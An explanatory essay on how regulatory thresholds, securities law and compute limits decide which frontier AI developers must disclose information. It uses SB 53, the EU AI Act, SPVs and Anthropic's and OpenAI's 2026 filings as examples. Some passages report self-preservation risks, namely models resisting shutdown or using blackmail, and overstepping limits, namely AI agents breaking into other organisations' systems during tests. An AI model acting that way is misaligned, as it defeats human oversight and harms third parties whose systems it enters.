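# Disclosure and oversight thresholds for privately held frontier AI developers

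## What a regulatory threshold does and which frontier developers are private

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks. Few companies attempt this because it takes so much computing power and money. Some are publicly traded, so securities law requires them to publish accounts and warn investors of serious risks to the business. Others are privately held and have to disclose far less. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also created safety duties, under which a developer may have to publish how it tests its models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents to the authorities. Some laws and proposals also require developers to register with a regulator or be examined by outside auditors.

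None of these laws applies in full to everyone who trains a model. A university group with a small language model poses nothing like the danger legislators have in mind, and the paperwork would burden it more than it would a large company. Each law therefore needs a rule to determine which developers have duties, and that rule is usually a threshold.

### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a fixed value. Whoever exceeds the value faces more regulatory scrutiny than whoever does not. A threshold therefore has three parts: the quantity, the value and the duty that follows. This definition suits most of the laws in question. The report began in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill called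 SB 1047 and asked a group of academics for a policy framework.

Many older laws contain such rules. The US Fair Labor Standards Act requires businesses with annual gross revenue of at least $500,000 to keep certain records. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, subjects banks with total consolidated assets of at least $250 billion to closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

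The quantity and the duty matter at least as much as the value, though public argument about AI laws tends to focus on the value. Changing the value changes how many developers the law covers, while changing the quantity changes which kind it covers. The duty determines how much harm a badly placed line does. If a law only requires a company to publish a document it has already written for its own use, covering the wrong company does little damage. But a line that is good enough for that rule may be much too crude for a law that lets a regulator stop a training run.

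Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds by what they measure:

- **Developer:** a property of the company, such as its headcount or revenue. US workplace safety rules, for instance, partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs.
- **Cost:** what goes into building the model, in money or in computation. The parallel they offer is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. It fits loosely, since emissions come out of a plant and computation goes into a model.
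- **Model:** what the finished model can do, for example how well it finds software vulnerabilities in a test. US law limits lead in children's products in a similar way, by laboratory measurement of the product itself.
- **Impact:** how widely people use the model. The EU's Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators write it into statutory definitions of a model because they want it to stand in for capability. Much of the dispute about compute thresholds comes from using this measure of input as a measure of output.

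The report's default advice is to choose a threshold measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to shelter start-ups should use revenue or headcount. If it worries that criminals will misuse a particular ability, it should test models for that ability. If it fears disruption from a model on which much of society depends, it should measure how widely the model is used.

Practical constraints complicate the choice of what a threshold measures. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can test capabilities only once the model exists and count users only after release. A law cannot sensibly regulate how a developer handles training data if the developer learns that the law applies only a year after using the data. Some quantities also lack an agreed method of measurement, and some are far easier for outsiders to check than others. An independent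 laboratory can rerun a capability test, but confirming a compute figure may require access to a data centre's records. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may achieve very little if each company decides for itself whether it is covered, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York.

Anyone can look up a listed company's revenue in its filings, but a private company's revenue is often known only to the company, its investors and the tax authorities. A revenue threshold is therefore hardest for outsiders to check for private developers, about which the public knows least. This matters mainly for companies with revenue near the threshold, since one with tens of billions of dollars in sales is clearly above it.

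### Two ways to get the line wrong

A threshold can place duties on developers that pose little risk (over-coverage) and leave out developers that pose a great deal (under-coverage). Nearly every threshold does some of both because it is a proxy. No instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so the law uses a measure that tends to rise with that chance. A threshold also sorts developers into only two groups, although risk varies by degree.

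Suppose a legislature wants to cover every developer whose risk exceeds a certain level. It cannot observe risk directly, so it covers every developer whose compute, revenue or other observable quantity exceeds a threshold. This rule may cover some developers whose risk does not exceed that level (over-coverage) and miss others whose risk does (under-coverage). Raising the threshold reduces over-coverage but increases under-coverage, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, the legislature must find a quantity that tracks risk more closely or use more than one.

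When a law uses several thresholds, its coverage depends on whether a developer must meet all of them or just one. Requiring a developer to meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold before the heaviest duties apply brings in fewer harmless developers but leaves out more of the dangerous ones. Requiring only one of the two covers more of both groups. California requires both for its heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act is closer to requiring only one. It uses compute as the default criterion for its strictest tier, but the regulator can consider other measures, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models that the numerical criteria miss.

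Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only criterion and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy initial filter that picks out developers for a closer look. If crossing the first threshold leads only to further examination, a false alarm does little harm, so the legislature can set *t* low and miss fewer of the developers that matter. The second stage is the weak point because somebody must be able to carry out the closer look, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that it is still unclear which risk evaluations deserve trust.

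They are harsher on ordinary measures of company size. A headcount rule could miss a small company with an influential model, and they give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The same rule could cover an enormous company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI, because headcount does not separate the AI work from the rest of the business. They also observed in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as small by headcount. That part of the argument is now out of date, at least where the measure is revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The objection still applies to a developer with a strong model and few sales.

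A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53, the narrower bill that followed SB 1047, as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The bill follows them only in part. Its heaviest duties do not depend on compute alone, as the report advised, but the measure it adds is annual revenue, the sort of general business yardstick the report cautioned against. Using both measures answers half of the objection, since a large bank or retailer that has never trained a frontier model stays outside the law however much it earns. A small developer with a dangerous model can still escape the heaviest duties, and the legislature knowingly accepted that gap for the time being. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, the legislature refers to not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier,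 but accepts that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Whether that was wise depends on which of the two errors does more harm. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so missing one developer could do more harm than years of needless paperwork. But the paperwork is certain and recurs every year, while the catastrophe may never happen. The case for a low threshold is stronger when the duties it triggers are light, as transparency rules are.

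### Frontier models and frontier developers

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time. SB 53 instead uses a fixed threshold, defining a **frontier model** as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. As computing gets cheaper, a model can exceed the threshold while being much less capable than the best systems, and a more efficient training method can keep a capable model below it.

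A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. Including developers that have only begun training lets duties attach before there is a finished model to examine. This is possible only if the threshold uses a quantity known in advance. Under SB 53, a **large frontier developer** must also have had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

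None of these definitions mentions ownership. A **privately held company** is one whose shares do not trade on a public exchange, and SB 53 treats it the same as a listed one. Such a company can be large and widely owned. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had raised $122 billion from investors that year and remained private.

### Who is still private

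At the start of 2026 xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were all private. By December only OpenAI was.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached the stock market inside another business. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, took it over in February 2026 according to Income Magazine's *SpaceX a încheiat prima sa zi de tranzacţionare*, which relayed CNBC. Avcioglu (2026), in *SpaceX shares jump over 11% in Nasdaq debut after record $75B IPO*, puts the merger in 2025, but the more specific date is probably the right one. SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June. In his report on the close of that first day, *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (2026), Avcioglu ranked the company among listed firms that include Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta. Anthropic followed on 19 November, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026)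 reported.

OpenAI has begun the process of going public but has not completed it. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Hits The Brakes On 2026 IPO As Altman Sounds Safety Alarm*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out a listing in 2026 and said the timing was ill-advised given concerns about AI safety, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). By 1 December, according to Exame, the company was working towards a listing in the first half of 2027.

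| Developer | Ownership in December 2026 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Listed | Through its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Listed | Trades in its own right |
| xAI | Listed | Through SpaceX, since 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Listed | Since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Privately held | Filed confidentially in June 2026; aims to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Mistral (France) | Privately held, as far as is known | No listing known |
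| DeepSeek (China) | Privately held, as far as is known | No listing known |

Newer laboratories usually start out private as well. Whether a company is a frontier developer under California's definition depends on the compute used to develop a particular model, not on how well known the company is.

A listing changes what outsiders know about a developer, as a comparison of the two closest rivals shows. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's amended registration statement of 2 November set out its quarterly revenue, an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and about $895.4 billion in commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's operating loss for its most recent quarter, about $13.5 billion, became public through the press, alongside growth figures that the company chose to release. These figures are financial and do not show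 how either company's models behave under test.

A listing lets the public buy shares and read the company's accounts, but it can still leave control with a handful of people. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a trust elects four of its seven directors, so holders of its ordinary traded shares cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust. Musk was to keep about 82.4% of the voting power in SpaceX, according to Avcioglu.

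Anthropic's listing shows a problem with tying safety duties to private status. A duty that applied only to private developers would have lapsed for Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November, although its models were the same as the day before. Ownership still matters because it affects how much outsiders can verify, including the figures on which other thresholds depend. Whether duties should depend on ownership, the model, the developer's size or its reach depends on how closely each tracks the risk, and on whether anyone but the developer can tell when it has crossed the threshold.

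## When a private company must disclose under company and securities law

US securities law requires a company to give the public regular information if it has offered its shares to the public or, if it has not, when its share register lists enough holders. Revenue and market value don't affect this duty. OpenAI could therefore close a funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion without having to publish its accounts. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026) reported that more than $3 billion of the money raised came from individual investors through banks.

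### Three routes into public reporting

A company must report under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, if it lists shares on a US exchange or sells securities to the general public. A public sale requires a registration statement, a long document on the company's business, finances and risks, and it starts the reporting duty even if the shares never trade on an exchange. An initial public offering (IPO) usually involves both a listing and a public sale. Section 12(g) of the Act extends the duty to companies that have done neither but have many shareholders.

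Section 12(g) applies to a company whose total assets exceed $10 million on the last day of its fiscal year. The company must register any class of its shares that has 2,000 or more holders of record, or 500 or more who are not accredited investors, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024). Holders of record are the owners named in the company's own register. An accredited investor is, broadly, an institution or a person wealthy enough for the law to assume that they can look after themselves. An individual qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 a year.

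Under the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*, a company that meets the test has 120 days from the end of the year to register. It must determine whether each holder is accredited as of the last day of the year, so an investor who was accredited when buying the shares may no longer count as accredited.

Any company able to train a frontier model has far more than $10 million in assets, so whether it must report depends on how many holders it has. Until Congress passed the JOBS Act in 2012, 500 holders of any kind were enough to require reporting, according to an SEC staff study of the counting rule. Facebook told investors in early 2011 that it expected to pass that limit and would have to start reporting by April 2012. It listed in May 2012. Today, a company with the same number of shareholders could stay private if most of them were accredited.

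Reporting companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the financial information in them. They report certain events, such as a change of control or the departure of a director, on Form 8-K, often within four business days. Anyone can read the filings immediately in the SEC's online database. Leaving the system is much harder than staying out of it, because a company that registered under section 12(g) generally must have fewer than 300 holders before it can stop reporting.

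In May 2026 the SEC proposed to relax these duties. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* describes a proposal to let listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework* describes another, under which no company, whatever its size, would enter the category with the fullest duties until it had reported for at least five years. If the SEC adopts both, a newly listed AI developer worth more than a trillion dollars could report less often, and under lighter rules, than it would today.

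### How thousands of owners can count as a few

A company can have many more owners than holders of record. The eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"* excludes from the count shares that employees received under a compensation plan, provided the company did not have to register the issue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If half of them held shares, counting those employees alone would have taken the company past 2,000 holders of record. Employee stock options have a separate exemption, and PolicyRisk's summary of its conditions includes giving option holders certain information.

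The exclusion covers only people who received shares as employees. An outsider who buys an employee's shares and appears in the register counts as a holder, so a private company has a reason to control resales.

The larger omission is investors who pool their money, because the same rule counts a corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation as one person. Many investors in private AI companies own their stakes through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), shell companies set up to make a single investment. Suppose 10,000 people invest in a developer through 50 SPVs with 200 members each. If 300 investment funds also hold shares directly and 5,000 employees hold shares from their pay, the developer has more than 15,000 owners but only 350 holders of record. It could raise another $100 billion from the same funds without getting closer to the limit.

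Most investors in listed companies hold their shares through custodians. An SEC staff answer reproduced in PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?* counts each account behind a custodian as a separate holder, so using a custodian does not reduce the count. Using an SPV can reduce it, because the SPV owns the shares itself and its members own interests in the SPV.

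As a safeguard, the rule requires a company to count the investors behind a vehicle if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form of holding serves primarily to get around section 12(g). The word "primarily" makes this hard to enforce, because an SPV's organisers can nearly always point to another purpose. For example, an SPV lets small investors reach the minimum investment and saves the company from collecting hundreds of signatures on every shareholder document.

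Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve, argues in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that special purpose vehicles (SPVs) kept companies below the limit by design. She was responding to announcements of 11 May 2026, in which OpenAI warned that unauthorised transfers of its equity through SPVs might be invalid and Anthropic declared any transfer without its board's approval void. In her view, both companies had benefited from SPVs for years and opposed them only as they prepared to list.

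Her account of how the vehicles affect the count follows from the rule. Her claim about motive is harder to establish, since she gives no figure for how many people invested through OpenAI's or Anthropic's registered holders. The disclosure gap is the same whatever the companies intended. Congress wrote section 12(g) to bring widely owned companies into public reporting, and these vehicles allow a company to be widely owned without meeting the test.

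### What a private share sale reveals

Private companies that sell shares without registering them must qualify for an exemption. Most rely on Regulation D, a set of SEC exemptions for private sales. Its most used provision, Rule 506(b), lets a company raise an unlimited amount from any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others, provided it does not advertise the offer. Under Rule 506(c), the company may advertise, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this.

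The company files a short public notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form names the company, its directors and its executive officers, identifies the exemption, and gives the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It does not include accounts, a discussion of risk or any information about the product.

Form D has a box for revenue, but the company may tick "decline to disclose". A company that answers picks a range, the highest of which is "over $100 million", so an accurate Form D could not show whether a developer had passed California's $500 million revenue test. Some companies file no Form D and rely instead on the Securities Act of 1933's general exemption for private sales.

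A private company still may not lie to its investors, because the rules against securities fraud also apply to private sales. Investors often know a good deal about the company's finances, since large funds negotiate rights to regular accounts before investing. The public has no such rights and learns about a private developer's finances mostly from leaks and company announcements. For example, OpenAI gave investors a forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027, which became public because, as Exame notes, a newspaper reported it.

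### Accounts by size in the United Kingdom

Britain requires much more disclosure from private companies. Almost every limited company must file annual accounts at Companies House, the public register. Larger companies must disclose more. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2025, a company generally counts as small if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, a balance sheet total of no more than £7.5 million and no more than 50 employees. For a medium-sized company, the limits are £54 million, £27 million and 250 employees. A private company above the medium-sized limits must file full audited accounts, with a strategic report on its main risks, within nine months of its year-end.

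A private company must also publish a statement on how it is governed if it has more than 2,000 employees, or if it has both turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet total above £2 billion. The company must name any governance code it follows and explain any departures from that code. If it follows none, it must explain why and describe its governance arrangements.

The law covers only companies registered in the United Kingdom. If OpenAI were one, it would far exceed the turnover limits, and its audited accounts for 2025 would have been public by the end of September 2026, assuming a calendar financial year. An American developer's British subsidiary reports only on itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has filed accounts for years although Google owns all of it. Its income comes largely from other companies in Google's group, so the accounts show little about what its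 models earn.

A country can require private companies to publish accounts without forcing them to list, as Britain does. The British rules do not require companies to disclose safety testing, because the governance statement covers how directors run the company and the risk report can be general.

### What Anthropic's registration statement added

Anthropic published no full accounts during most of its growth. Its valuation rose nearly sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, which the SEC could read but the public could not. A company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic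 did so on 26 October, nearly five months after the submission and 24 days before its shares began trading. OpenAI's draft was still confidential in December.

The filing contained Anthropic's first public audited annual accounts. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. It grew fourteenfold from $1.16 billion in the first half of that year to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported a loss of almost $81 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss involved no spending. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the higher value of those shares as a loss. Without the accounts, an outsider who knew only the size of the loss could easily have thought the company was close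 to collapse.

The filing also described how the co-founders' control of Anthropic could end. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their special voting share. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the share without payment. People need this sort of information to know who could overrule a decision to release a dangerous model.

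Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. According to IBTimes Australia, the company added that damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure. This also matters to potential victims, who would need someone able to pay them.

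Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the difficulty of keeping models under control mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down the danger. His account and that of CBS News can both be right, because CBS News selected the most alarming passages while he judged the overall emphasis. SEC rules require a company to describe the factors that make an investment risky, and it can do this by explaining what its models might do, without publishing how often they did it in tests.

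More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power, and two of which own large stakes in it. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026), Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, found no breakdown in the financial part of Anthropic's filing of what it pays each company or earns through each. Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts for computing power, although SEC rules require a company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends. The filing did give some future commitments by supplier, which Mowshowitz, quoting a Wall Street Journal report, lists as $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's. These figures partly answer the complaint, but investors still can't tell how much of Anthropic's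 business depends on any one of the three companies.

Their other complaint is about tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. It did not report how many tokens it processed for customers, what it earned or spent on each, or how much of its contracted computing capacity was in use. Their comparison is with oil and gas producers, which must report volumes, average prices and average production costs under common definitions.

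The figures matter because Anthropic typically commits to computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay whether or not customers use it. In the third quarter of 2026, its computing costs rose by 77% and its revenue by 47%, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss. Strauss and O'Reilly think the SEC can largely close the gap in disclosure about suppliers with existing rules, but that token reporting needs a new industry standard. Their criticism applies to the documents as they stood on 3 November, the day after Anthropic amended its filing.

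Everything on their list would help an investor judge whether Anthropic will make money. Token volumes might also help a regulator see how much people depend on a model. But a complete answer to both complaints would not include any safety tests.

### Should size create a duty to the public?

Several US law professors had argued for wider disclosure by large private companies before AI developers reached this size. Jennifer Fan, in *Regulating Unicorns* (2016), called for more disclosure from private companies worth at least $1 billion. Ann Lipton, in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), made the case for disclosure designed for people other than investors. George Georgiev, in *The Breakdown of the Public-Private Divide in Securities Law* (2021), traced how changes in the law allowed companies to grow very large while remaining private. Put together, their work supports an argument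 along these lines:

1. Very large companies affect people who own no part of them, including workers, customers and anyone harmed in an accident.
2. Investors can demand information before they hand over money, while other people have nothing to bargain with.
3. In the United States, those other people have learned about large companies mainly from documents written for investors.
4. A company can now become very large without producing such documents.
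5. A duty to inform the public should therefore depend on a company's size or its effects on others, whether or not it has sold shares to the public.

Events in October 2026 fit the claim about bargaining power. Anthropic gave investors some financial details at an event before it published its filing, so they had the details before the public did. Some investors then valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Stock markets were falling at the time, so the details may not explain the whole drop.

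In the years before a developer lists on the stock market, it may already be training frontier models while the public has no accounts to read. An opponent could say that this gap will close without intervention, because frontier AI costs so much that developers eventually need the stock market, which both xAI and Anthropic reached in 2026. That makes a permanent gap less likely, but a developer can prolong the gap by postponing its listing when conditions do not suit it, as OpenAI has done.

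A more serious objection is that investor disclosures are a poor way to make AI safer, even if every large developer has to publish them. Under US law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Harm to third parties meets that standard mainly when it is likely to cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

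The size of the company makes this worse. In an earlier article, *Too Big to Disclose* (2017), Georgiev argued that very large companies can leave out matters that are very important in absolute terms because they look small relative to the company's total business. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal, so a $1 billion loss would have been less than 1% of that. Materiality does not depend on percentages alone, and a deadly accident would surely matter to investors, but a near miss that cost the company nothing might not.

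The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies tell investors. Gesmer Updegrove expects the scrutiny to focus on revenue, financing and spending commitments (*SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026). A financial regulator has good reason to concentrate on these, but no particular expertise in judging whether a developer tested a model properly.

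This objection is weaker against Lipton's position than against a simple call to bring private companies under SEC reporting. If the public needs different information than investors do, lawmakers can write a separate disclosure requirement for that purpose. They would still have to decide what a developer publishes, who checks it and what happens if it is false. Financial accounts would have the narrower use of letting outsiders check whether a developer has passed a revenue threshold and whether it could pay for the damage it causes.

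### Would a listing bring incidents to light sooner?

Securities law has one rule for sudden events that resembles a safety duty. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days, describing the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's finances. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

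The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no fixed number of days. No deadline applies to an incident that the company has not discovered or that it considers immaterial.

The rule also defines an incident narrowly, as an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems that puts those systems, or the data on them, at risk. It was written for companies that are hacked. It may not apply to an AI developer whose model breaks into somebody else's network if the developer's own systems and data are safe. The gap is wider outside cybersecurity. CNA explained in September 2026 that a US developer which discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. State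 AI laws separately require incident reports to public authorities.

Two incidents from 2026 allow a rough test. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

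| Developer | Status at the time | Date of event | Date of discovery | Date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; later in July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Private | From April | Not public, as far as is known | 30 July |
| Google | Listed through Alphabet | No comparable incident with public dates known | – | – |
| Meta | Listed | No comparable incident with public dates known | – | – |

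Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The four-day rule would not have shortened that interval. If OpenAI had been a listed company and had decided on Monday 20 July that the incident was covered and material, it would have had to report by Friday 24 July. It disclosed the incident before the end of the month anyway, so the rule could have brought disclosure forward by a week at most.

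A stock market listing might have made more difference at Anthropic, where at least three months passed between the earliest break-in and the disclosure. That depends on when the company discovered what its models had done and whether it would have considered the break-ins material. If it learned of them only in late July, the delay was a failure of monitoring, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it.

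These cases are too few to show whether listing causes faster disclosure. Both dated episodes happened at companies that were private at the time, so there is no listed company to compare them with. The empty rows for Google and Meta could mean that nothing similar happened there, that nobody noticed, or that the companies did not disclose it. Anthropic's listing in November will eventually allow a comparison within one company, but its models, its monitoring and the AI laws that apply to it will also have changed, so a faster disclosure in 2027 might not result from the listing.

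## Thresholds based on the model: training compute and capability

Securities law applies to a developer because of who owns its shares, while the AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union apply because of the models it trains. All three laws single out models by training compute. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at a tenth of that, 10^25.

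The advanced AI chips developers were buying in 2024 each perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and might average 40% of that in a large training run. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost around $140 million.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law based on training compute can take effect before a model exists, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance. Using compute also saves lawmakers from setting separate limits for model size and data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for relying on compute, but call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

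Compute was also a good guide to capability when lawmakers chose these numbers. Developers build a language model mainly through pre-training, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. As Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), researchers found that prediction errors fall steadily as developers add compute and data, so a company can roughly forecast a model's average error before training it. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast, and some appeared without warning.

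Because compute is expensive, a high compute threshold exempts small developers without a separate test of company size. Toner and Fist made this point in their 2023 summary of a series of expert workshops on frontier AI, when the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Supporters of SB 53 repeated it in comments quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis. The protection weakens over time because the price of a given amount of compute tends to fall.

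*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper written soon after the veto of SB 1047, points out that this reasoning uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and that either proxy can fail. Even if compute measured capability perfectly, a developer might build a very capable model that poses little danger because few people can use it.

### The American line and the European presumption

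The figure of 10^26 entered US policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on their most powerful models to the federal government. The order described these models as ones that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and directed the Commerce Department to write a technical definition. Until then, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. *Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models around that time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so no developer had yet reached the main threshold.

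President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted its main threshold. California did not adopt the order's lower threshold for biology models. Its law, SB 53, covers only models trained on broad data, so it excludes a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, which the order would have covered.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the developer can contest this. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech could exceed 10^23 operations and still fall outside the rules, because it can do only one kind of task.

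According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced models and so should be exempt from the extra duties. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting for a decision risks being in breach.

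This argument should get easier to make for any given model as the field advances, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A model just over the European threshold used less than a fortieth of that, so its provider could plausibly say that it is far from the frontier.

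The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact, including the number of people who use it, match those of the most advanced models. Neither California nor New York explicitly gives any official this power, as Sexton notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026). California's definition also gives developers no way to contest a model's classification, however badly the model performs.

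### Working out the figure

For an ordinary language model, developers and researchers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction goes into the formula.

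Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The result is 4% below the American threshold. The formula also works well on a real model. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. If this later training adds another 10%, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26. That is over the American threshold if the law counts the later training.

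California's law does. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads the definition the same way. Other measures count differently:

| Measure | Line | What counts | The example model, with its later training |
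|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Compute used to train the model; the definition does not mention later training | Unclear |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26, with a cost above $100 million | Training, with a separate line of 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning a model already covered | Below, if the later training counts as fine-tuning |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | The original run plus later modifications | Above |
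| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Cumulative training compute; the Act's recitals mention pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Above, even before the later training |

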